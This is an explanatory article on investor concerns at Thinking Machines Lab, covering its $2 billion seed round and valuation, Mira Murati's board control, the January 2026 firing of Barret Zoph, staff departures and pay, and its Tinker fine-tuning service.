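# Investor worries at Thinking Machines Lab after the January 2026 co-founder departures

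## Thinking Machines Lab and its first $2 billion

Thinking Machines Lab is an American artificial intelligence company that Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, launched in February 2025. Most of her first recruits also came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July 2025 the start-up announced that investors had put about $2 billion into it, although it had no product or revenue. In January 2026, two of its co-founders and a senior researcher returned to OpenAI on the same day. News reports, most of them based on unnamed sources, then described more staff preparing to leave, a staff meeting that had gone badly, the lack of a clear product strategy, and difficulty raising money at a $50 billion valuation. How much this should have worried investors depends partly on what they had bought in 2025 and how much power they had kept.

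### Murati and her co-founders

Murati joined OpenAI in June 2018, after jobs at Tesla and the augmented-reality start-up Leap Motion, and led the development of ChatGPT, according to Business Standard's *Ex-OpenAI tech chief launches AI startup, hires staff from ChatGPT maker*, a Reuters report of February 2025. She was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, during Sam Altman's removal, according to Silicon Republic's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches AI start-up* (2025). She resigned in September 2024 and was talking to investors within a month. People close to her said there was no clear product vision at that stage and that she was focused on recruiting researchers, mainly from OpenAI, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private technology companies.

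Two of the seed investors, the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Basis Set, name the same six founders on their websites (Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, which also gives their roles, and Basis Set's *Thinking Machines*). Murati was chief executive. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had just spent about five months at its rival Anthropic, became chief scientist. Barret Zoph, an OpenAI vice president of research who had resigned on the same day as Murati, became chief technology officer. Lilian Weng had also been a vice president at OpenAI, working on safety. Luke Metz and Andrew Tulloch were senior technical staff who, according to Contrary Research, had worked on large-scale training and evaluation at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) describes Sam Schoenholz, the researcher who left with Zoph and Metz in January 2026, as a member of the "founding team", the wider group of early researchers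 and engineers, but he was not a co-founder.

Four of the six co-founders had left by the end of July 2026. Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, Zoph and Metz went to OpenAI in January 2026, and Weng stepped down in July and rejoined OpenAI within days (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*).

Reports about this company often give different figures, including for how many of its early staff came from OpenAI. On launch day, Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted "at least seven" of 29, which is the number of people she lists by name. Reuters put it at roughly two-thirds of about 30, and Silicon Republic at about 20 people. Weights & Biases' *Thinking Machines Lab* went through the team and counted 21 of 29. The higher figures are close enough to one another that seven is best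 read as a minimum. Around 70% of the launch team had worked at OpenAI, which therefore knew their abilities well.

### The seed round

According to press reports in October 2024, Murati was seeking a little over $100 million. By April 2025 she had doubled her target from $1 billion to $2 billion, and Garfinkle (2025), in *The oxymoron of Mira Murati’s reported $2 billion seed round*, asked whether a round of that size could be a seed. A seed round is a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors and usually raises a few million dollars. Three weeks later, Garfinkle (2025) wrote mostly about Murati in the newsletter *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, which ended with a list of the day's other deals, including seed rounds of $12 million and $6 million.

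On 15 July 2025 the company confirmed that it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led the round, meaning that it negotiated the main terms. The company also named as investors the venture capital firm Accel, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the trading firm Jane Street, and ServiceNow and Cisco, which sell software and networking equipment to businesses. Fenwick, the law firm that represented Cisco, gives the same list. Lightspeed, Basis Set and Sarah Guo's firm, Conviction Partners, also invested. The technology writer M.G. Siegler has disclosed that GV, where he used to be a partner, is an investor as well.

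Investors had to commit at least $50 million each, according to Chowdhury, who cites Business Insider. If that minimum held for everyone, the round had at most 40 investors, and a $50 million investment bought about 0.4% of the company.

Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, calls it the largest seed round in the history of venture capital. She attributes its size to Thinking Machines entering late and needing computing power and talent to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had years of head start. The word "seed" is a little misleading here, because seed money normally pays for a small team to find out whether an idea works. Thinking Machines raised this money to build models "at the frontier of capabilities", in the words of its website, which requires buying or renting chips on a very large scale. Some of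 what Nvidia and AMD invested could well come back to them as sales.

### Why some reports give $10 billion and others $12 billion

Reports of the same round valued the company at $10 billion in June 2025 and $12 billion in July. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) said the number had "since shot up", but the difference almost certainly has a more mundane explanation.

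A start-up's valuation can mean either of two things. The pre-money valuation is the value that the company and its new investors agree to put on it before the investment goes in. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. Here the first was $10 billion, the investment was $2 billion, and the second was therefore $12 billion. The investors' share of the company is the investment divided by the post-money valuation:

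$2 billion ÷ ($10 billion + $2 billion) = 16.7%

Dividing by the pre-money figure, which is an easy mistake, would give 20%.

Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) appeared on 23 June, three weeks before the announcement. It cited people familiar with the deal, who said the company had raised close to $2 billion at a valuation of $10 billion "before the investment". Contrary Research describes the $12 billion valuation as post-money, so the investment itself can explain the difference without a rise in price.

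The figures from April and early May are less certain. Reports at the time valued the company at $10 billion without saying whether that included the $2 billion investment. If it did, the pre-money value in the spring was only $8 billion, and SiliconANGLE would be right that the price rose by $2 billion, though it would have risen by 23 June, not in July. More likely, the reporters repeated the headline number that Murati was giving investors. The 16.7% is approximate, since the company said "about" $2 billion and Bloomberg's sources said "close to" it. An investment of $1.9 billion at the same pre-money value would have bought 16.0%.

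Each valuation is the price per share in this one deal multiplied by the total number of shares, including the founders' shares, which carry different rights from the investors'. Nobody offered either amount for the whole company.

### What the investors were paying for

The investors invested when Thinking Machines had no product or revenue, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*, a Reuters report on the July announcement. Murati promised a first product "in the next couple of months", with a large open-source part, for researchers and start-ups that develop their own models. This became Tinker, which came out in October. The investors also committed their money without a detailed plan. Some funds turned the deal down because Murati's pitch contained nothing about products or finances, according to people familiar with it cited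 in Maginative's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*.

Murati did have experienced staff, whom the company's website introduced through things they had made elsewhere, such as ChatGPT, Character.ai, the Mistral models and the programming library PyTorch. Basis Set's page on its investment repeats that list almost word for word. Over the summer, Meta offered several of the researchers large pay packages, and all of them at first said no. Murati sent her staff a flattering news story about this but warned them not to gloat, since the company had not yet built a product. Two people who saw the message described it to The Information, a subscription technology news site, for its profile *The $10 Billion Enigma of Mira Murati*.

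Don Butler, managing director of Thomvest Ventures, explained to Garfinkle how such a bet can make sense. He said an investor is buying "an option in the next Meta, the next Google". If the company fails, a large company such as Microsoft would probably still pay one or two billion dollars to hire the team, and the investor would get the money back through the liquidation preference. This term, included in most venture deals, entitles investors to recover what they put in before the founders and staff receive anything from a sale of the company.

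The preference ordinarily lets investors choose between their money back and their percentage of the sale price. Butler was explaining how an investor might reason, not describing the contract, so these figures are only illustrative. If a buyer paid $2 billion for Thinking Machines, a 16.7% share would be worth about $333 million, but the seed investors could use the preference to take the whole $2 billion. At any price between $2 billion and $12 billion, they would do best to take their $2 billion and leave the rest to everyone else. Above $12 billion, their percentage would be worth more. At $50 billion, it would be worth $8.3 billion, ignoring the effect of later share sales.

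Butler's reasoning that investors can assume they will get their capital back "because it's her and her team" depends on somebody buying the company to get its people. A rival that can hire those people one by one, or three in a day, has much less reason to buy the company, and hiring them pays the investors nothing. Investors could then recover only the unspent cash and the value of whatever the company has built. Losing a few senior researchers is a setback for most start-ups, but because investors had priced Thinking Machines on its staff, the departures also weakened their protection if the business failed.

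### Murati's control of the board

The second weakness in that protection is that investors could not decide on a sale. In spring 2025, while the round was still open, The Information obtained documents sent to potential investors and published their main terms under the headline *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*. Murati's board vote would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. With four other directors, for example, she would have five votes to their four. She would therefore win every vote she took part in, however many board seats investors gained in later rounds.

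The Information's follow-up, *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, described this as essentially full veto power over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving their pay. Lawyers told the site that it was unprecedented. The seed investors, who owned about 17% of the company, could not override the board through a shareholder vote either. Garfinkle, also citing The Information, reported that the founding team's shares would carry 100 times the votes of standard shares. At that ratio, people who own just over 1% of a company can outvote everyone else.

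These terms were reported before the deal closed. The company declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not respond to her. Maginative's June article, published after the deal closed, describes the board control as already in place, and investors went ahead with a round marketed on those terms, so it is reasonable to assume that the signed terms are close to the reported ones.

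The investors Garfinkle asked disagreed about how much the provision mattered. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures thought that it "invalidates the core function of the board", because other directors lose their say in decisions such as when to sell. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures was less concerned, calling it a governance innovation, and had seen something similar within the previous month in a deal at a defence AI start-up. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings thought such provisions sometimes just formalise the control a founder already has. Stevens has a point about ordinary times, when a founder who carries a company's reputation is hard to overrule whatever the contract's terms. The formal rule starts to matter when directors have lost confidence in the founder, and at Thinking Machines they could not then replace her, force a sale or block one of her appointments.

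An unhappy investor could still argue with her or try to sell. Selling is difficult because a private company's shares have no public market and the company can usually restrict who buys them. Investors had more leverage in the next funding round. Garfinkle notes that founders have to re-earn this kind of control, because if performance is mediocre, investors in later rounds write more traditional governance back into their terms. Existing investors can press for the same change by refusing to put in more money or by making a normal board a condition of investing again. The pressure on a founder depends on how soon she needs the cash. A company with a few dozen staff could live on $2 billion for a very long time if it weren't training frontier models.

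## The all-hands meeting of 14 January 2026

Murati was trying to raise more money, at a valuation of about $50 billion, when she told her staff on Wednesday 14 January 2026 that she had fired Zoph, her chief technology officer. By that evening OpenAI had announced that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Reporters broadly agree on the order of events but give different reasons for the firing. The reason matters to investors because firing one executive for good cause is a much smaller problem than losing three senior people who were already planning to leave.

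### Monday 12 January

On Monday, two days before the firing, Murati met with Schoenholz, Zoph and Metz at Schoenholz's request, according to a New York Times story that appears in shortened form as Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*. The three men had become deeply unhappy with the start-up's direction and had already urged Murati to strike a deal with a larger company, which she had not done. Zoph had also been talking to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, since October 2025 about returning to OpenAI, and had kept this from Murati.

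The Wall Street Journal's account of the meeting, which The Independent relayed the following week, focuses more on Zoph's own position. In that account, Zoph and two others argued that he should have more decision-making power, and Murati responded by asking why he hadn't been doing his job in recent months. This is almost certainly the meeting in the Times story, because the number of people and the two days between the meeting and the firing both match. Two newspapers therefore report that it took place. The complaints they describe are compatible, since people who dislike where a company is heading often want more say in running it.

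Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in a memo to her staff on Wednesday that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was "considering leaving". The journalist Alex Heath saw the memo and quoted it in *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*, an issue of his newsletter, Sources. It is unclear whether Zoph said this in the meeting with Metz and Schoenholz, where Murati faced a demand for more authority, or at another point that day.

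### Wednesday 14 January

Murati announced Barret Zoph's firing to staff at an all-hands meeting. Kylie Robison, a reporter at the tech publication Core Memory, broke the news on X, citing two sources. *Barret Zoph Reportedly Fired From Thinking Machines By Mira Murati* (Gairola, 2026) reproduces her post, which places the announcement at an all-hands "today" and names Soumith Chintala as Zoph's successor. The Information, citing its own source, a person familiar with the matter, also reported that Murati told staff about the firing at this meeting.

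The same person told The Information that during the meeting two more researchers, Metz and Schoenholz, separately posted on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, that they were quitting. This detail makes the meeting sound disastrous, but it comes from one unnamed person. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* says the meeting descended "into chaos" and the resignations caught Murati off guard, but it summarizes The Information's reporting and so is not a second source. Heath, who had his own sources, called the meeting "tense" and wrote that at least a couple of other employees resigned after it, but did not mention the Slack messages. Metz and Schoenholz certainly left, because OpenAI announced their hiring that day, so only how they resigned is uncertain.

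Murati's public statement was much milder than what she reportedly told her staff. She wrote on X, "We have parted ways with Barret Zoph," and then praised Chintala. According to The Information, Simo posted about an hour later that OpenAI had hired all three men. Both posts were up by 5:32 p.m. in San Francisco, when Bloomberg Law published *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), which quotes Simo as writing that the move had "been in the works for several weeks".

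Simo had already decided that Zoph would report to her and that Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph, according to Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*. A company is unlikely to arrange three senior hires and their reporting lines in one afternoon, so "several weeks" is believable. If the Times is right that Zoph's talks with Altman began in October, it may be an understatement. Zoph's return to OpenAI was brief. In August 2026 he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

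Chintala, the new chief technology officer, is a co-creator of the programming library PyTorch. He had joined Thinking Machines only in November, according to Sources. Murati's post called him "a brilliant and seasoned leader" and a major contributor to the team. She named him as successor on the day of the firing, so she had probably made up her mind before the all-hands began. His appointment immediately filled the vacancy with someone well known in the field, but he was not one of the six co-founders whom the seed investors had backed.

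Some secondary reports wrongly date the meeting to 15 or 19 January. Gairola's article, published shortly before midnight on the 14th, already included Robison's post about the all-hands, which rules out any later date. The 15 January date may come from one version of WIRED's *Two Thinking Machines Lab Cofounders Are Leaving to Rejoin OpenAI*, which had OpenAI announcing the hires, and Simo sending her memo, on "Thursday". WIRED's newsletter, *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, puts both on Wednesday. Time zones add to the confusion, since Bloomberg Law published its report on Wednesday afternoon in San Francisco, but the page gives the time in UTC, as 1:32 a.m. on 15 January. The 19th was the following Monday, and somebody may have mistaken an article's publication date for the date of the meeting. The Decoder, for example, places the meeting "last week" and the departures "this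 week".

### Why Murati fired Zoph

Murati, Simo, Zoph and several unnamed people have given overlapping explanations of the firing.

| Explanation | Who gave it | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| "Unethical conduct" | Murati, speaking to staff | Two sources cited by Robison; one person cited by The Information |
| Poor performance | Murati, speaking to staff | One person cited by The Information; the Wall Street Journal, relayed by The Independent |
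| Speaking with competitors | Murati, speaking to staff | One person cited by The Information |
| Sharing confidential information with competitors | A source close to Thinking Machines | One source cited by WIRED, which could not verify it with Zoph |
| Zoph had said he might leave | Simo, in her memo | The memo itself, which WIRED and Heath saw |
| The company had learned that he was leaving | Zoph | His statement to the Wall Street Journal, relayed by The Independent |

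Two outlets reported conduct as a reason for the firing, and two reported performance. The Information's first short item cited "unethical conduct", and its fuller article cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. Each version came from one person. The two versions are more compatible than they seem, because the Journal also reported an internal statement in which Murati told employees that there had been problems with both Zoph's performance and his conduct. It is therefore fairly safe to say that she gave her staff both kinds of reason. It is much harder to judge whether the reasons were good, since the people who described the company's side to reporters did so anonymously. A source with direct knowledge told WIRED that the company's leadership believed Zoph had engaged in serious misconduct in 2025, which broke Murati's trust in him.

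The two explanations that involve competitors sound alike, but one is far more serious. Most people who move from one AI company to another speak with a competitor first, and Zoph's reported talks with Altman would be enough to make the charge of talking to a competitor true. Passing on confidential information would be a breach of trust and possibly of contract, and could also cause trouble for the recipient. The only support for this second allegation is a single source on Thinking Machines' side. WIRED's newsletter on 15 January was more cautious than the magazine's first report, saying that the company raised concerns internally about whether Zoph had shared such information at around the time it learned that he was returning to OpenAI. By that account, the allegation was a suspicion that arose late. Sources and Gairola both repeat it but credit WIRED, so they add no evidence, and investors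 should give the allegation very little weight.

Simo's memo is the best documented of these accounts. WIRED and Heath both saw it, and Bloomberg quoted it at some length, according to Kahn and Goldman, so its wording is not in doubt. But all three outlets were reporting one person's account, and the Times does not place her at Monday's meeting, so she presumably heard the story from Zoph. She accepted that Murati had fired him. She also told her staff that they might have seen claims that this was for "unethical reasons" and that OpenAI did not "share these concerns". She had an obvious motive for saying so, since OpenAI had just hired Zoph, but the company had also employed him before and had more to go on than his word.

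Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment that week, but he later gave the Journal a statement. He said that Thinking Machines fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving the company". He also said that the company had never cited performance or unethical conduct to him as the reason, and that any suggestion otherwise was "false and defamatory", as The Independent quotes him. His denial is mainly about what the company told him. Murati could have given Zoph no reason and then given her staff two, so his statement and the accounts of the all-hands could both be accurate.

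The Journal's sources said that Zoph had moved to a technical role with fewer responsibilities in July 2025, and that Murati had worried about his productivity in recent months. Zoph replied that managers often go back to individual work and that he had taken part in several projects. If the sources are right about July, he had been doing a smaller job since the month the company announced its seed round. His departure would then have disrupted day-to-day management less than his title suggests, although investors had paid partly for that title.

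Accounts also differ on how much Murati knew when she fired Zoph. WIRED's source said she fired him before knowing he was going to OpenAI, which the newsletter contrasts with Simo's memo. Both could easily be true, because Zoph could have said on Monday that he was thinking of leaving without saying where he would go. His own version, that he "would be leaving", is harder to reconcile with the memo, in which Simo wrote only that he was considering it. If Murati did tell the all-hands that he had been speaking with competitors, she must have had some idea by then that he was talking to a rival. The most likely reading is that she already distrusted him, learned on Monday that he might leave, and fired him before he could resign. His possible departure would then have prompted the firing, and her complaints about his work and conduct would explain why she didn't try to keep him.

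None of the reported accusations concerns Metz or Schoenholz. Simo's "several weeks" covered all three hires. If she was right, OpenAI had been recruiting Metz and Schoenholz since at least December, and Murati would probably have lost them whatever she did about Zoph. On the night of the announcement, several investors told The Information that it had caught them completely off guard. They had more reason to worry about the weeks of recruiting than about the firing, because OpenAI could be making offers to other employees in the same way.

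## How many employees left, and why

On 15 January 2026, the day after the all-hands, Alex Heath reported in Sources that more Thinking Machines employees were in talks to join Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz at OpenAI. His sources said that at least a couple of others had already resigned and that they expected more to follow. Heath wrote that the talks were fluid and that it was unclear how many people would eventually leave.

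### The count in January

WIRED's own source expected at least two more employees to join OpenAI in the coming weeks, though the magazine credited Heath with reporting it first. The same day, Kahn and Goldman reported that Lia Guy was leaving for OpenAI and that Ian O'Connell was also leaving, but they did not give O'Connell's destination. Guy and O'Connell are probably the "couple" in Heath's newsletter, so adding his figure to theirs would count the same people twice.

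The Information counted five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI, according to The Decoder. This matches the named departures, since Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy went to OpenAI and O'Connell went elsewhere. A later WIRED article reported that Metz and at least three other researchers were leaving for OpenAI. With Zoph, that makes at least five going to OpenAI, at least one more than The Information counted. Either another researcher had resigned by then, or WIRED included someone who had agreed to go but had not yet left.

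On 22 January, a New York Times story reposted by Infinity Compliance reported that "another nine or so" of roughly 100 employees had gone to OpenAI or had received offers from it. Together with the first three, that is about 12% of the staff, but the figure includes people who had only received offers and may not have left. Other outlets had reported only five or six actual departures.

Later figures suggest that many of the nine stayed. By mid-May OpenAI had hired five members of the founding team, including Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). If all nine of the others had also joined OpenAI, at least seven must have come from the 60 or so employees hired after the founding team. It seems more likely that several people turned OpenAI down, or used its offer to ask Murati for more.

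### Meta's recruiting and the founding team

Meta hired a co-founder away from Murati before OpenAI did, and it has taken more people overall. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approached her about buying the start-up in 2025, but the talks did not get far, according to Sources. Meta then tried to hire individual researchers. All those it approached that summer declined, The Information reported, but co-founder Andrew Tulloch changed his mind in October. A Thinking Machines spokesperson confirmed the move and attributed it to personal reasons, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Tulloch had previously spent 11 years at Meta before joining OpenAI in 2023.

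Many articles say Tulloch's pay at Meta is $1.5 billion over six years, but this is probably wrong. The Wall Street Journal reported that he refused Meta's original offer, which could have reached that value with the maximum bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price. He joined months later for an undisclosed amount, according to 杨 (2026), in *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职*, a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting. Meta had called the $1.5 billion figure "ridiculous". The Next Web's *Meta has hired five founding members of Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) still treats it as what he reportedly received, and concludes that Meta was willing to spend more on the start-up's people individually than the roughly $1 billion it had reportedly offered for the entire company. That comparison has little support without the $1.5 billion figure.

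After January, Meta did most of the hiring from Thinking Machines. Joshua Gross, an engineer who had helped build Tinker, then the company's only product, moved to Meta in March. Devendra Chaplot left for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the same month. Business Insider published the most thorough count available in May, based on LinkedIn profiles and interviews with four sources. It found that 13 of the 42 founding team members had left. Meta had also hired a well-known researcher from outside the founding team.

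The table shows where members of the founding team first went after leaving Thinking Machines. The last column adds Lilian Weng's July move to Business Insider's figures. Its totals are minimums because others may have left since May.

| First destination | The Next Web, 21 April 2026 | Business Insider, 13 May 2026 | With Weng, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 5 | 6 |
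| xAI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Share of 42 | 21% | 31% | 33% |

The Next Web also says that Murati's company had lost "the majority of the team it was built around", but its own list of departures has nine people. Even counting Weng, the company lost a third of its founding team, although it did lose four of its six co-founders.

About 18 months after its launch, Thinking Machines had kept 28 of the 42 people on its founding team, or 67%. Losing a third looks more ordinary beside the retention rates that The Next Web quotes for researchers at larger laboratories, which are 67% at OpenAI and 78% at Google DeepMind. The comparison is rough, because the periods may differ and a founding team ought to be more loyal than researchers in general. Still, investors who were shocked by the losses should have expected something like them, given how often people in this field change jobs.

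All 13 people in Business Insider's count went to one of three rivals. The count may have missed a few people who left without a new job, since LinkedIn doesn't reliably show such departures. But if unhappiness alone had driven people out, at least some of the 13 would probably have gone somewhere other than a well-funded competitor.

### New hires

The company grew throughout, from about 30 people at its launch in February 2025 to roughly 100 in January 2026, according to the Times, and around 140 in late April, according to TechCrunch's *Meta’s loss is Thinking Machines’ gain* (2026). In May, a person familiar with the matter told Business Insider that it had more than 150. By these approximate figures, Murati hired about 50 more people than she lost in the four months after the all-hands.

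Thinking Machines appeared to be hiring more researchers from Meta than from any other employer, according to TechCrunch's review of LinkedIn profiles. They included Piotr Dollár, a research director who had spent 11 years at Meta and co-authored Segment Anything, an influential model for picking out objects in images. Weiyao Wang joined in April after eight years at Meta. Business Insider also named Kenny Yu, who came from the small group Zuckerberg had set up to catch up with the leading laboratories. Recruits from outside Meta included Neal Wu, a founding member of the coding start-up Cognition. Carina Hong, who runs the AI mathematics company Axiom Math, told Business Insider that Thinking Machines tried to poach her researchers more than anyone else did.

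These hires are better evidence about the company's health than the headcount is. Dollár and Wang had secure jobs at one of the best-paying employers in the industry, and Wang, at least, arrived after three months of bad press, so they presumably asked hard questions before accepting. But even experienced researchers can't immediately replace a group that has worked together for years. Investors ended up with a larger team, but it was less familiar to them and lacked some of the people they had funded.

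### Pay

A former OpenAI researcher who was in contact with Thinking Machines employees gave the most specific account of why people left in January. The researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise" and that OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. This is the view of one unnamed person who was not among those leaving.

Business Insider reported in May that some offers reached well into nine figures, in cash and shares over several years, according to a member of the founding team who had left. It also cited Sam Agre, co-founder of the recruiting firm People In AI, who said the company's ordinary staff were so hard to lure away that he sent them messages with "$1.5 million" in the subject line. The careers page at Thinking Machines advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers. The gap between those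 salaries and the outside offers is somewhat misleading, because the salaries leave out shares, which are most of what a start-up offers.

Thinking Machines differed from its rivals mainly in how soon employees could turn their shares into money, and how sure they could be that the shares would be worth anything. Kahn and Goldman note that Google and Meta can give researchers publicly traded shares, sometimes on schedules that let them sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were not public, but both had talked about listing within a year or two. A researcher at Thinking Machines held shares with no public market in a company without a finished model. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers have another reason to hurry, because they fear AI systems will soon do more of their work and reduce what they can charge for it.

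Money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because everyone turned down Meta's enormous offers in the summer of 2025. Something must have changed by the winter to make similar offers more attractive. Staying may have become less valuable. Employees who expected the company to raise money at a $50 billion valuation had a strong reason to hold on to their shares, and that reason weakened as the fundraising dragged on. If so, the fundraising trouble and the departures made each other worse.

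Pay is also the least embarrassing explanation for Thinking Machines, since any start-up can lose a bidding war with Meta. It may still be true, but investors should keep in mind that the company benefits from it.

### The vesting cliff

Business Insider's sources said that many of the founding team also reached their one-year vesting cliff in early 2026, after which their shares vested monthly. Start-up employees usually earn their shares gradually, and those who leave before the cliff keep none of them.

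Suppose an engineer joins with a grant of 4,800 shares that vests over four years, a common arrangement. If she leaves after 11 months, she gets nothing. After 12 months she keeps 1,200, and each further month adds 100. If she leaves for Meta after 14 months, she keeps 1,400 shares and gives up 3,400.

The cliff therefore explains the timing of a departure much better than the decision to leave. Our engineer still loses most of her grant, so a rival has to offer her enough to make up for it, and more if she thinks Thinking Machines will succeed. The timing fits Gross and Chaplot, who left in March, just over a year after the company's launch. It fits Tulloch less well, since he left in October 2025, probably before he had been there a year. Some of the January group may have passed their cliff, because Murati had started the company in late 2024, but OpenAI had been recruiting them for weeks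 by the time they left.

Dan Walter, an independent compensation consultant, told Business Insider that retention at technology start-ups was the lowest he had ever seen, and that some people in his field now wanted the first vesting cliff to come after five years. A start-up would probably struggle to recruit anyone on those terms while Meta was offering shares that people could sell within months. Thinking Machines took a milder step in March, when it advertised for someone to redesign how it hands out equity, with a base salary of up to $425,000.

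### Computing power

Kahn and Goldman suggest that a shortage of AI chips may also have pushed people out. Researchers need large numbers of chips to test their ideas, and the big laboratories buy so many that Nvidia treats them as priority customers. A young company has one advantage: with few customers to serve, it can devote nearly all its chips to research. Axios also lists access to computing power among the things top researchers say they care about.

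The argument is plausible, but it is about young laboratories in general, and Kahn and Goldman quote nobody who left Thinking Machines for this reason. The company has since signed agreements with Nvidia and Google that should make chips easier to get. Weng left after both agreements and, according to Axios, said she did so because being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job.

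### Whether OpenAI meant to hurt the fundraising

The unnamed former OpenAI researcher who talked to Fortune about money also speculated that Fidji Simo saw a chance to hinder Murati's fundraising by hiring away prominent staff, but did not claim to know what Simo was thinking. Kahn and Goldman thought the reporting lines might be a sign of this motive, since Zoph was to report to Simo, who led OpenAI's product work, and not to Mark Chen, its head of research. They also offered a more innocent explanation, that the three men wanted to build products.

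OpenAI had good reason to rehire three proven former employees, whether or not it hurt a competitor's fundraising. That damage might have been welcome, but nobody has produced evidence that it was the purpose. An investor in Thinking Machines would be just as worried about the next resignation whatever OpenAI's motive.

### Unhappiness with the company's direction

Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz disliked where the company was heading, according to the Times. WIRED later reported that the tension between Murati and Zoph does not entirely explain why others left. Disagreement over what to build is therefore a serious explanation, at least for these three. The evidence is weaker for everyone else. The former researcher quoted by Fortune had heard of frustration about the product direction but said the issues "have been resolved more recently".

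The co-founders' next moves are another reason not to put too much weight on the lack of a clear plan from Murati. Metz stayed at OpenAI for about seven months before joining Meta in August 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Zoph left OpenAI for Google the same month. Tulloch stayed at Meta for about 11 months and had put off leaving until it launched its new models and assistant, according to Albergotti (2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*), who could not establish why he was going. OpenAI and Meta had far more money and computing power than Thinking Machines, and products people already used, but they couldn't keep these three for a year. A clearer plan might have delayed their departures from Thinking Machines but probably would not have prevented them.

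## The criticism that the company had no clear product strategy

People close to Thinking Machines told Alex Heath in January 2026 that the company had no clear product or business strategy. In the same issue of Sources, Heath himself wrote that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all made real progress in 2025, while Thinking Machines had not been training a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model built from scratch. He added that its only product was still Tinker, a service for adapting other companies' models. Anyone could check the number of products, but the rest of the criticism depended on what insiders said.

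Other reporters heard similar complaints. One person told WIRED there had been "misalignment on what the company wanted to build" and that the argument had gone on for a long time. According to Contrary Research, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz disliked the company's direction and proposed at their meeting with Murati that Zoph have the final say over technical decisions. By then they had talked to both OpenAI and Meta about moving together.

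These accounts show a serious disagreement, but it may have been about an existing plan rather than the lack of one. The proposal about Zoph suggests that part of the argument was over who got to decide. Anyone planning to leave also has a reason to call the company directionless, although nobody has established that the three men were Heath's sources.

### How Tinker works

Tinker is for organisations that want to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further so that it does a particular job well. The customer picks an open-weights model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. The customer then supplies data and writes a short program that sets out how the model should learn. It might learn by copying good examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt.

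Tinker lets the customer write her program as if for a single processor, then adapts it to run on many graphics chips at once, which normally takes specialist skills (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also saves copies of the model during training and recovers from hardware failures. After training, the customer can run her version of the model on Tinker or take it elsewhere.

The service keeps costs down with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. A large model stores what it has learned in big grids of numbers. A grid with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. LoRA builds the change to that grid by multiplying two thin grids, such as 8,192 by 32 and 32 by 8,192, which together hold about 524,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the original. Several customers can also share the same machines. LoRA often gives somewhat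 worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, according to SiliconANGLE, but in September 2025 Thinking Machines described a version that it says comes close.

Researchers got good results from Tinker early on. Contrary Research reports that a Stanford group raised a model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15% to 50%, and that a Princeton team trained a model to solve 88.1% of the problems in MiniF2F, a test of formal mathematics.

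### Who pays for Tinker, and how much

University groups are good for a new product's reputation but rarely have large budgets. Companies with valuable private data make better customers. Thinking Machines sells Tinker to the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, which wants AI that is better at financial tasks, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*. The forecasting company Mantic has used Tinker since its launch and described its work in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. The main alternatives for such customers are to fine-tune a closed model through its maker, with little control over the training, or to hire engineers and manage the chips themselves.

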